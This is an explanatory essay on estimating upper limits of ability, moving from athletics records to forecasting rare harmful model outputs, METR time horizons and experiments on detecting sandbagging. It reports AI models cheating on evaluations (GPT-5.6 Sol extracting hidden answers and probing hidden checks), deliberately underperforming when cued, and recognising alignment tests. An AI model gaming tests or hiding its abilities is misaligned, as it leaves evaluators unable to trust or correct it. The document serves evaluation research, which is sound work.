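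In *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (2006, journal version 2008), John Einmahl and Jan Magnus applied the theory to athletes' personal bests to estimate "ultimate" records, meaning the best marks possible in principle with the knowledge, equipment and drug laws of the time. *Ultimate Records in Athletics using Extreme Value Theory* (Gruisen, 2017) lists their results. Einmahl and Magnus gave no ultimate record for some events, such as the men's 400 metres, because they could not rule out a shape parameter of zero or more. The table compares their ten estimates for men with the best marks as of 16 June 2026 in Track & Field News' *Men's World Records*, including marks awaiting ratification.

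| Men's event | Estimated ultimate record (2008) | Best mark by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 9.29 s | 9.58 s |
| 200 m | 18.63 s | 19.19 s |
| 800 m | 1:39.65 | 1:40.91 |
| 1,500 m | 3:22.63 | 3:26.00 |
| 110 m hurdles | 12.38 s | 12.75 s |
| Marathon | 2:04:06 | 1:59:30 |
| High jump | 2.50 m | 2.45 m |
| Shot put | 24.80 m | 23.56 m |
| Discus | 77.00 m | 75.56 m |
| Javelin | 106.50 m | 98.48 m |

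Nine of the ten estimates still stood, but this is weaker support than it seems because a generous limit is hard to break. The 100-metre estimate has since moved closer to the actual record. Einmahl and a colleague revised it to 9.51 seconds in *Ultimate 100m World Records Through Extreme-Value Theory*, and Einmahl and He (2025) put it at 9.56 in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, using 25,244 times by 5,618 men. They stress that 9.56 is a best guess, which a runner might well beat. Their 95% limit of 9.49 seconds is therefore the better upper bound on human speed under present conditions.

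The marathon estimate was far too slow. Tilburg University's announcement of the study said that men could improve the record by at most 49 seconds, but in April 2026 Sabastian Sawe ran 1:59:30 in London, beating the estimated limit by more than four and a half minutes. World Athletics has ratified his time, according to KBC's *Sabastian Sawe’s sub-two-hour marathon ratified by World Athletics* (2026).

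Better shoes are part of the explanation. According to NBC Sports' *Sabastian Sawe runs first sub-2-hour marathon race, shatters world record in London* (2026), shoe technology has helped lower the record in recent years. *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (Arderiu and de Fondeville, 2021) modelled the best road times from 2001 to 2019 and found that times improved with the new shoes in five of six events. The estimate applied only to the equipment of its day, so it was not wrong to the extent that better shoes explain the faster times.

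But shoes cannot explain why the estimate first failed, because Dennis Kimetto ran 2:02:57 in 2014, more than a minute faster than the estimated limit, and Nike did not release its new shoe until 2017. The original estimate had a shape parameter of −0.27, which put the endpoint close to the existing record. Gruisen suggests that the record at the time stood out from the other times, making it look nearly unbeatable, and that later fast times lengthened the tail. Gruisen's estimate used data up to 2017 and a shape parameter of −0.17. It gave an ultimate time of 1:59:55, which Sawe has also beaten, though his time is within the 95% interval of 1:57:00 to 2:02:09.

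More data did not always improve the estimates. The 2008 estimate for the women's marathon, 2:06:35, remained unbeaten after Ruth Chepngetich set a record of 2:09:56 in October 2024. Gruisen's 2017 estimate was 2:15:17, and the lower end of its interval was 2:12:57. Arderiu and de Fondeville, who allowed for both the new shoes and a steady trend, estimated that the fastest possible time in 2025 would be 2:12:55, almost three minutes slower than Chepngetich had run the year before.

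The trend a model assumes can greatly change the limit it estimates. In *Is Ruth Chepngetich's Marathon World Record Valid?*, Mabe and Smith (2025) tried to predict Chepngetich's result at the 2024 Chicago Marathon from the ten fastest women's times in each Chicago race between 1998 and 2023. If times had improved along a straight line, the probability that the endpoint for 2024 was below 2:10 was about 3%. If the trend had changed in 2016, the probability was about 98%. The second model fitted better, but a model with an earlier change fitted better still, so the choice of year was also uncertain.

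Extreme-value estimates also assume that nobody is holding back. If every lifter in a gym stopped at 140 kg to avoid attention, the estimated endpoint would be near 140 kg.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

The rule of three uses only whether each trial succeeded. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) combined extreme-value theory with a more informative measurement, each test query's *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that the query will lead the model to produce a specified harmful output. This probability could be one in a million even for a query that the model refused every time anyone tried it.

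Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises without limit as p approaches 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries than any in the test.

The straight line means that −ln p for the most dangerous query expected shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose that factor is 2 and the most dangerous query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸. The most dangerous query would then have a probability of 10⁻⁴ in a thousand queries, 0.01 in ten thousand, and 0.1 in a hundred thousand. A test of a thousand queries would almost certainly produce no harmful output, but its scores would already show the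 highest probability rising as the number of queries grew.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them as the test, and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments the target was one particular sentence, because they could calculate its probability without sampling thousands of answers.

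The extreme-value forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries, was off by a factor of about 250. The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while the simpler method was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. A 50-fold error may not matter if the true probability is one in a billion, but it matters a great deal near one in a hundred.

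They also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful output when each query is asked once, for up to 500,000 queries. This chance could be high even when no single query was likely to work, because many small chances add up. Forecasts made from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. In a more realistic check, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword from the correct instructions. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 0.17 on average, and 75% of them correctly predicted whether it would exceed one half.

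The largest of these extrapolations spanned a factor of about 1,000. Checking a forecast at the scale of companies' models, which answer billions of queries, would have cost too much. The later queries also came from the same source as the test queries, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails. Jones and colleagues did not study how accurate the forecasts remain when the queries change.

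The method also cannot show that a model will never do something. It assumes a tail with a shape parameter of zero, which has no endpoint, so the forecast probability approaches 1 as the number of queries grows. That assumption is reasonable for estimating the risk from a given number of queries, but it rules out a limit before any data are examined.

Evaluators can instead search directly for a query that works, or train the model to show the behaviour. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may miss such queries, or find ones too rare to come up in ordinary use. A rare find is a false alarm for a company estimating how often its customers will see a harmful answer. For an evaluator asking whether the model can produce one at all, it establishes a lower bound that holds however many other queries fail.

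## Scaled tests: estimating ability near and above the hardest task

Failures are more informative when the tester knows how hard each task was. Examiners and AI evaluators have no standard unit of difficulty, so they have to build a scale and then find where on it a system starts to fail.

### How answers become an ability estimate

*Item-response theory*, the method behind the latent-trait account of ability, uses the record of who got what right to estimate both the difficulty of the questions and the ability of those answering them. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published its simplest formula in 1960. It puts ability θ and difficulty b on the same scale:

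P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. Each further point of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7.

Suppose a test has three questions, with difficulties −1, 0 and 1, and a candidate gets two right. For any value of θ, the chances of answering each question correctly add up to the expected number of correct answers. The θ that best fits the candidate's answers makes this sum equal 2. At θ = 0.8 the chances are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which add up to 2.00, so the estimate is 0.8.

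The estimate depends on how many questions the candidate got right, but not on which ones. Someone who missed the easiest question and passed the other two would also get 0.8. The formula therefore treats Burden's erratic chess computer, which beats a champion and loses to an amateur, as an ordinary player whose results were unusual by chance. Testers have to check separately whether failures become more common as difficulty rises.

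If the candidate gets all three right, no finite θ gives an expected score of 3, because the chance of getting each task right is always below 1. The chance of three correct answers is 0.32 at θ = 1, 0.82 at θ = 3 and 0.97 at θ = 5, and it keeps rising towards 1, so the best-fitting ability is infinite. The answers still give a lower bound, because a candidate with θ below about −0.4 would get all three right less than 5% of the time.

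A tester can still get a finite estimate from a perfect score by adding a prior. If she assumes that abilities follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable θ is 0.9. With the same answers from the candidate, a standard deviation of 3 gives 2.5 and a standard deviation of 10 gives 4.5.

Evidence from a harder question can do the same. If the candidate fails a fourth question, of difficulty 4, the estimate becomes 2.8. But one failure is weak evidence, because a candidate with θ = 6.9 would still fail that question 5% of the time. If she fails ten such questions, and the failures are independent, her upper limit by the same 5% standard is about 2.9.

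If every candidate so far has failed the question, the tester cannot get its difficulty of 4 from their results. The formula would give it an infinite difficulty, for the same reason that a perfect score gives an infinite ability. The failures show that the question is too hard for these candidates, but not by how much. The questions most useful for setting an upper limit on the best system are therefore the ones whose difficulty is hardest to estimate from results, and the tester needs some other way to rate them.

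### When a test runs out of hard questions

A *ceiling effect* is the loss of information when a system passes nearly all the hardest tasks in a test. On the three-question test, candidates with abilities of 5 and 8 would average 2.97 and 3.00 correct answers. The test can hardly distinguish them, even though the stronger candidate's odds of success on any question are about twenty times as high.

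Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how common this is among 60 text-based tests of language models. They call a test *saturated* when its top models have scores too close to distinguish and near the highest level anyone has observed. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / (standard error of the difference)

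The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the sampling error. Of the 60 tests, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high. Older tests and tests with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, though only four tests had secret questions. Tests written by experts seemed to saturate more slowly.

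The count of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate sampling error. They treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so that a few very large tests don't dominate the results. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 92% on 1,000 questions, their index is 0.79, which is high. Counting all 1,000 questions would make it 0.0006, which is very low. They found that counting every question left the ranking of the tests much the same but moved about four-fifths of them into a different category.

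The index can also be high when scores are low, because it uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling. A test on which five models clustered around 30% would look saturated. Akhtar and colleagues warn against reading such a cluster as a solved task and note that a new kind of model may score above it. The cluster also doesn't show that 30% is the most any model could score.

Some ceilings come from faulty tasks. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that, in the programming test SWE-bench Verified, many of the tasks models often failed had graders that rejected correct solutions. Once models pass nearly all the other tasks, broken ones make up a growing share of their failures. An evaluator who counts those failures as real will get a finite estimate of the models' upper limit that mostly reflects errors in the test.

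### Human working time as a scale

METR rates tasks by how long they take people. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them, and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the rest of the procedure. A model normally gets six runs at each task. METR then fits a curve to the results, which in its basic form is

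ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The *time horizon* is the value of t at which p is one half. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that this is item-response theory with human time in place of an unknown difficulty. A task that no model has solved can still have a place on the scale, provided that a person has solved it.

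A model's horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, so it can sometimes complete longer tasks. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and β is 0.6, so that each doubling of task length cuts its odds of success by about 45%. It then has an 80% chance of success at 48 minutes and a 5% chance at 120 hours. Any of these three lengths could count as "the most it can do".

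In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that METR's tasks would leave plenty of room above current models if the bar were 80% or 95%. This is a fair point about reliability, but an evaluator worried about a dangerous ability may care about success rates far below 50%, and models reach the test's upper limit sooner at those rates. METR does not report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

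A curve also hides large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator could not have identified the tasks beyond GPT-5's ability from their length alone.

### Claude Mythos Preview at the end of the scale

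In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the harder tasks lowered the top of the horizon's 95% interval from 21 hours to 12, while the estimate itself barely moved, from 4.8 hours to 5.3.

Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged collection as nearly saturated. METR estimated the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't to bracket its ability, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest.

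METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a still stronger Anthropic model, in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR concluded that it could still use its tasks to distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, but that estimates above 16 hours were too unstable for precise comparisons or for extending a trend.

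The lower end of that interval is more reliable than the upper end because many tasks lie near it, so it rests on a good number of passes and failures. It is also a better lower bound than "at least 16 hours", which marks where METR stops trusting its measurements, since the interval allows a horizon of half that. The upper end, 55 hours, depends on a handful of long tasks and on the assumption that success keeps falling along the fitted curve. METR had little data that could have shown whether the model would do just as well on 100-hour tasks as on 16-hour ones.

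### Three horizons for one model

METR had a different problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it gets a better result by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it built its intermediate submissions so that they revealed information about hidden checks.

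The estimate of its horizon depended mostly on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Score them as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Score them as successes | over 270 hours |

Scoring a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. Nobody knows whether that's true, because the model didn't finish an honest attempt, so the estimated horizon could be too short. Scoring it as a success mixes the ability to do long software projects with the ability to find holes in a test. The result was also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

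Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The remaining tasks may also be an unfair sample if the model tends to cheat when honest work is hard. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the horizon may partly reflect how the testers phrased the rules.

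METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

This resembles the inference from the half-finished building, because METR knew how earlier models had improved and expected this one to be similar. That is a reasonable way to estimate ability when direct measurement fails, but it is least reliable for models that depart from the trend, and an upper limit is meant to cover those models. The benchmark scores are a partial check on that expectation, but they came from OpenAI, which had the most interest in the result. OpenAI also reviewed METR's post before publication, though METR says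 it did not change its conclusions in response.

### How well human time measures difficulty

An upper limit expressed in hours is only as accurate as the task times used to calculate it. METR has no valid human timings for 29% of its 228 tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. The gap is worst among the longest tasks, where people had completed timed attempts for only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more.

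*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The time horizons take to double was much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. These data therefore support estimates of how fast models are improving better than estimates of a particular model's horizon, such as 12 hours.

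Even if task lengths are measured perfectly, difficulty may not rise steadily with length. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, using results from 26 AI systems. They found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems than two-minute tasks, although difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Extending a system's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

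The pool of tasks matters at least as much. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people timed on them know little about the project beforehand. *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reported that in October OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A line through those two figures puts the 50% point at roughly two hours.

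In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such figures to argue that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The horizons forecasters extrapolate from general capability scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from the people used for comparison, because an expert who knows a project may finish up to ten times faster than a capable newcomer.

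The evidence seems to better support the narrower conclusion that a horizon describes one pool of tasks and can be too high or too low for another. The shorter figures from inside companies aren't upper limits on ability either, because an agent may fail at real work when nobody has told it exactly what they want. The token budget also affects the results.

METR has since tried to extend its scale. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newer evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgment. METR's staff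 found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

Evaluators can still find failures by testing models on open-ended work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including two of the strongest available, met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees. But such tasks are harder to put on a scale, because people have to judge the results and may disagree about whether the work was good enough. A verdict of "not useful" also doesn't show how far the model was from success.

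### Rating tasks by what they demand

Another way to place tasks that no system has solved is to examine what they require. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues rate each task with 18 written rubrics, which cover dimensions such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the method to choose small sets of test questions, describes the ratings as levels from 0 to 5 assigned by the language model GPT-4o.

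Suppose a model passes questions that demand level 4 knowledge of science and level 1 spatial reasoning, but fails when the spatial demand rises to 3. It might have the same overall score as a model with the opposite weakness. Rating each demand separately lets an evaluator predict that the first model will struggle with a new question about folding a molecule in space, even if it has all the chemistry knowledge it needs. A single scale of difficulty, such as how long the task takes a human, would not reveal this weakness.

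Because the levels come from rubrics, they don't depend on which systems or people have taken the test. Zhou and colleagues say that scales of this kind do not saturate, but a particular set of questions still can, since passing every level 5 question shows only that a model reaches at least level 5. The ratings may also be less reliable near the top of the scale if the model that assigns them cannot solve the tasks and misjudges what they require.

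Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor on the demand ratings and report that it forecasts success well on individual questions outside its training data, including questions from new tasks and new benchmarks. This is better evidence than a good fit to old results. However, a new benchmark may make demands no greater than those in the training data. Estimating an upper limit requires accurate predictions for demands above that range, and accuracy within the range doesn't guarantee accuracy above it.

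### Checking a curve beyond its data

A scaled test gives a usable upper estimate only if the system reliably fails some tasks and evaluators confirm that those tasks are solvable, fairly graded and honestly attempted. The difficulty ratings for those tasks also have to be accurate, and these are the tasks with the fewest human timings. Even then, a claim about harder tasks depends on the shape of the curve relating success to difficulty.

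The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found could mislead an evaluator. Suppose her longest tasks took two minutes, a model's success rate fell to 50% at that length, and she extended the line with the earlier slope of 0.6. She would predict success on only 9% of 30-minute tasks. If difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes, the true figure would be close to 50%, and her upper estimate would be far too low.

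The evaluator could look for such errors by hiding the longest tasks, fitting the curve to the rest and comparing its predictions with the hidden results. Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on held-out data, but they split it at random, which mostly checks predictions within the range already covered. Splitting by length would be a harder test. This works best on older models, which fail enough of the existing tasks to show where the curve bends. For a new model that passes nearly everything, the evaluator has to assume that success will decline as it did for the older models, until someone writes tasks that the new model fails.

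## Controlled experiments: recovering abilities that were hidden on purpose

A failed task is evidence of an upper limit only if the system was trying and the testers used a method that could bring out its best. With an ordinary AI model, nobody can check this directly, because nobody knows the best it can do. Researchers can get round this by training a model to hide something it can do, then seeing whether testers who don't know the secret can recover it. Comparing the testers' results with what the model does when it isn't hiding the ability shows how much they missed.

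### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. A tester without the password sees only scores like the weak model's, but the researchers can use the password to confirm that the ability is still there.

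In these experiments, a model counts as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary, because the prompt would then supply the ability.

The main experiments used four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining the bug in a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice questions. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on correct answers, without using the password, and counted how many answers it took to unlock them. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information.

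Demonstrations in one subject often unlocked other subjects too, even when each had its own password. But demonstrations in a subject the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the others.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. On the code-explanation task, scores levelled off well below what the model achieved with the password, however many reference explanations it trained on. Training on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's level but often left them far below their true level. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions such tests can support.

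Training by reward, in which the model makes its own attempts and the correct ones are reinforced, recovered most of the hidden performance on writing and explaining code. It did much worse on mathematics, where the model was imitating one so weak that there were few correct attempts to reinforce. This method cannot distinguish a model that never shows its ability from one that has none, so its failure is poor evidence for an upper limit.

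### Which methods recover the most

Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They tested the methods on ordinary password-locked models and on a new kind they designed to be harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the hidden ability from both kinds, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, did not. For code writing, only further training worked on the harder kind. Combining methods tended to help. The researchers recommend further training wherever evaluators can do it.

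An evaluator who tried only the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that good prompts are enough to recover hidden abilities. So a method's success on one task is weak evidence that it will work on another, even for models that hide their abilities in the same way.

All this assumes that someone can supply or recognise a correct answer, which may not be true when a model knows more than its testers. A 2026 experiment by Ryd and colleagues, described in The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, tested this case. One team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers when instructed, which it did up to 90% of the time. Another team tried to recover its real performance using weaker models and ten verified answers.

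| Training method | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations from a weak model | 85–94% |
| Demonstrations from a very weak model, on mathematics | 40% |
| Ten verified demonstrations | 83–99% |
| Rewards alone | almost none in most cases |
| Weak demonstrations, then rewards | 88–99% |

Rewards alone failed partly because the weaker model accepted convincing wrong answers, so the reward rose while accuracy did not. Demonstrations first got the model being trained to attempt correct answers, which rewards could then reinforce. The recovery is more impressive because the team that hid the ability knew how the other team would train the model and had prepared for it, although both teams knew that there was something to recover.

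### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, the testers don't know which models have hidden abilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran two such games at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, with partners at FAR.AI and Anthropic. In the main game, a red team prepared five models, of which two were password-locked and three had no hidden abilities. Some of the models also had harmless quirks of style to confuse the testers.

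The testers, called the blue team, first had 160 person-hours in which they could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity. They then had 80 more in which they could also train the models. The last two columns give the probability they put on each model's hiding something:

| Model | What it was hiding | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | abilities on many tests | 25% | 96% |
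| Oak | ability on computer-security puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | nothing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | nothing | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | nothing | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the testers were right only about Oak. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which had more hidden ability than any other model. With training, they were right about Cedar and Maple but no longer suspected Oak.

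Tossing a coin for each model would have got two and a half right on average, and one or none right 19% of the time, so five models are too few to show that the methods are worse than guessing. The rules may also have encouraged exaggeration, because winning required at least 90% confidence that a model was hiding abilities if it was, and at most 50% if it wasn't. But the game shows that a skilled team can spend weeks on a set of models and be confidently wrong. In an easier trial game, the testers had identified one of two locked models and flagged none of the three others.

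Yew was a copy of a small model that the testers already had for comparison, padded to look larger. They expected a larger model to do better, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. Prompting also misled them, because models with no deliberately hidden abilities sometimes improved as much as the locked ones, even when the prompts had nothing to do with the task. The testers never found a principled way to tell which gains were signs of hidden abilities.

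Examining internal activity worked better. The testers used *probes*, simple detectors trained to tell from a model's internal state whether it is being honest or deceptive. The probes gave high readings on Cedar across many tests, but they also reacted to harmless quirks of other models, so the testers didn't rely on them. Asking models directly is no more dependable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 questions about sandbagging to five ordinary models. Three never falsely confessed, but the other two did so on three and six of the questions.

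Training on one correct demonstration of the test's task worked best. It fully recovered the hidden performance of both locked models, although the testers ran out of time to try it on Oak's puzzles during the game. Mahran's proof that a perfect imitation of a weaker system is undetectable doesn't apply here, because it covers a model that stays the same, and training changes the model.

This method also raised false alarms. Baobab gained ten percentage points on a test of advanced science, and the comparison model gained ten on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses after one demonstration, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves. Their gain is therefore almost no evidence of how well they could play before.

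Taylor and colleagues therefore think that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers routinely train models on demonstrations. This suits someone estimating an upper limit, because she needs the model's best score and not the reason for its earlier low one. However, the estimate then applies to the model after a little training rather than to the model as it stands.

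Oak's result also casts doubt on the assumption that the true level is known. The password raised its score on the security puzzles by 13 points, but training on one demonstration raised it by about 35, so the password level was only a lower bound on what Oak could do. The other 22 or so points may have come from ability that the password did not unlock, something the demonstration taught, or both.

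### Adding noise to a model's weights

Training needs correct answers for each kind of task. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed a test that doesn't. They add small random numbers (noise) to a model's weights, increase the noise in steps and repeat the evaluation at each step. Noise should lower an ordinary model's score, but if a model is holding back, the noise may disrupt the holding back before it destroys the ability, so the score would rise first.

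Their measure is the improvement ratio:

φ = (best score with noise) / (score without noise)

A model that scores 40% normally and 60% at some level of noise has a ratio of 1.5. Tice and colleagues tried about a hundred levels of noise with each of five random patterns and took the best score. The best of some 500 scores will usually be a little higher than the normal score by luck, so even an ordinary model can have a ratio slightly above 1.

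Ordinary models had average ratios between 1.00 and 1.14. Underperforming models, most of which had been instructed to underperform, had averages between 1.18 and 10.3. A simple classifier given only the ratio was right 96% of the time on models it had not seen in training. In one case, Mistral Large had not been told to underperform but had come across a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. It solved 20 of 30 problems without noise and all 30 at the best noise settings.

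The test worked much less well on AISI's models. Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where Cedar and Oak were hiding an ability and 1.04 on tasks where they were performing well. Even 1.09 is below the 1.14 that one ordinary model reached in the earlier study. Noise often improved the unlocked models too, so the test could not distinguish deliberate underperformance from ordinary poor elicitation. The ratio probably depends on how the models were made to underperform, because it was typically around 2 when Taylor and colleagues simply told models to do so.

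If a noisy copy solves more problems, and does so again on a fresh set, the weights held more ability than the first score showed. If noise never helps, the result is less informative, because the model may have no hidden ability or the noise may have damaged the ability along with whatever was hiding it. Tice and colleagues expected this damage to be a bigger problem on harder tasks such as software engineering, where success depends on more fragile behaviour.

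### Whether models hold back without being told to

Experiments with planted abilities show what testers would miss if a model were hiding something, but not how often models do this. "Unprompted" sandbagging can mean several things. The instructions may give a model a goal and let it discover that a high score would interfere with that goal, or they may mention only the consequences of a high score. The most worrying case is a model that holds back in an ordinary test with no such cue.

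There is good evidence that some models, such as Mistral Large, underperform in response to cues. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet underperformed to remain helpful, although its instructions did not give it that goal. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid losing abilities, so that it could better pursue a long-term goal. Goals stated in the instructions strongly affected how deceptively it behaved.

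There is much less evidence of sandbagging without cues. AISI's trends report of December 2025 found that models could sandbag when prompted but found no evidence that they attempted it spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). This null result is hard to interpret. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that researchers have to measure sandbagging against a model's ability, which may be unknown. Researchers usually compare a plain test with one that gives the model a reason to do badly, so a model that held back in both would show no difference.

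A model can also underperform without doing so strategically. Taylor and colleagues note that a developer might try to remove a dangerous ability but only suppress it. Training a model not to refuse might remove its open refusals but leave it quietly giving worse answers. In both cases, the evaluator's score would underestimate the model's ability.

### Awareness of being tested

In 2026, Apollo tested GPT-5.5 by giving it reason to think that high scores could lead OpenAI to remove abilities or block its release. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that did not sandbag on any of these tasks. It answered every question correctly on two of the tests and scored 99.6% on the third, where it had an incentive to score below 50%.

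Apollo also read the model's reasoning. On that third test, 52% of the samples that included the incentive showed moderate or stronger signs that the model thought it was in an *alignment evaluation*, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. None of the samples without the incentive did. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the scores give little behavioural evidence of sandbagging, but cautions against reading too much into them because of these signs of awareness.

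A model that recognises a test for sandbagging may answer honestly because it would anyway or because it can tell that the test rewards honesty. The scores fit both explanations. But the contrast between 52% and zero suggests that the incentive revealed the test, so GPT-5.5 may be less suspicious in a plain test of ability, which has no such incentive. Awareness of being tested also doesn't by itself indicate underperformance, since people who know they are taking an exam usually try harder.

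GPT-5.5's near-perfect scores show that the questions were also easy for it, and they are good evidence that it did not hold back on those questions in those scenarios. They are weaker evidence about dangerous abilities, where nobody knows what a model would score at full effort. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that prompts optimised to provoke underperformance produced far more of it than hand-written ones, so a test that finds no underperformance in a few hand-written scenarios covers only a small part of what a model might meet.

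Later figures for awareness are hard to interpret. Forkast reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives 22%, not 43%, so the rate seems to depend heavily on the version, the scenarios or both. The fall to 16% could mean that the model recognized tests less often, or that it mentioned them less often when it did.

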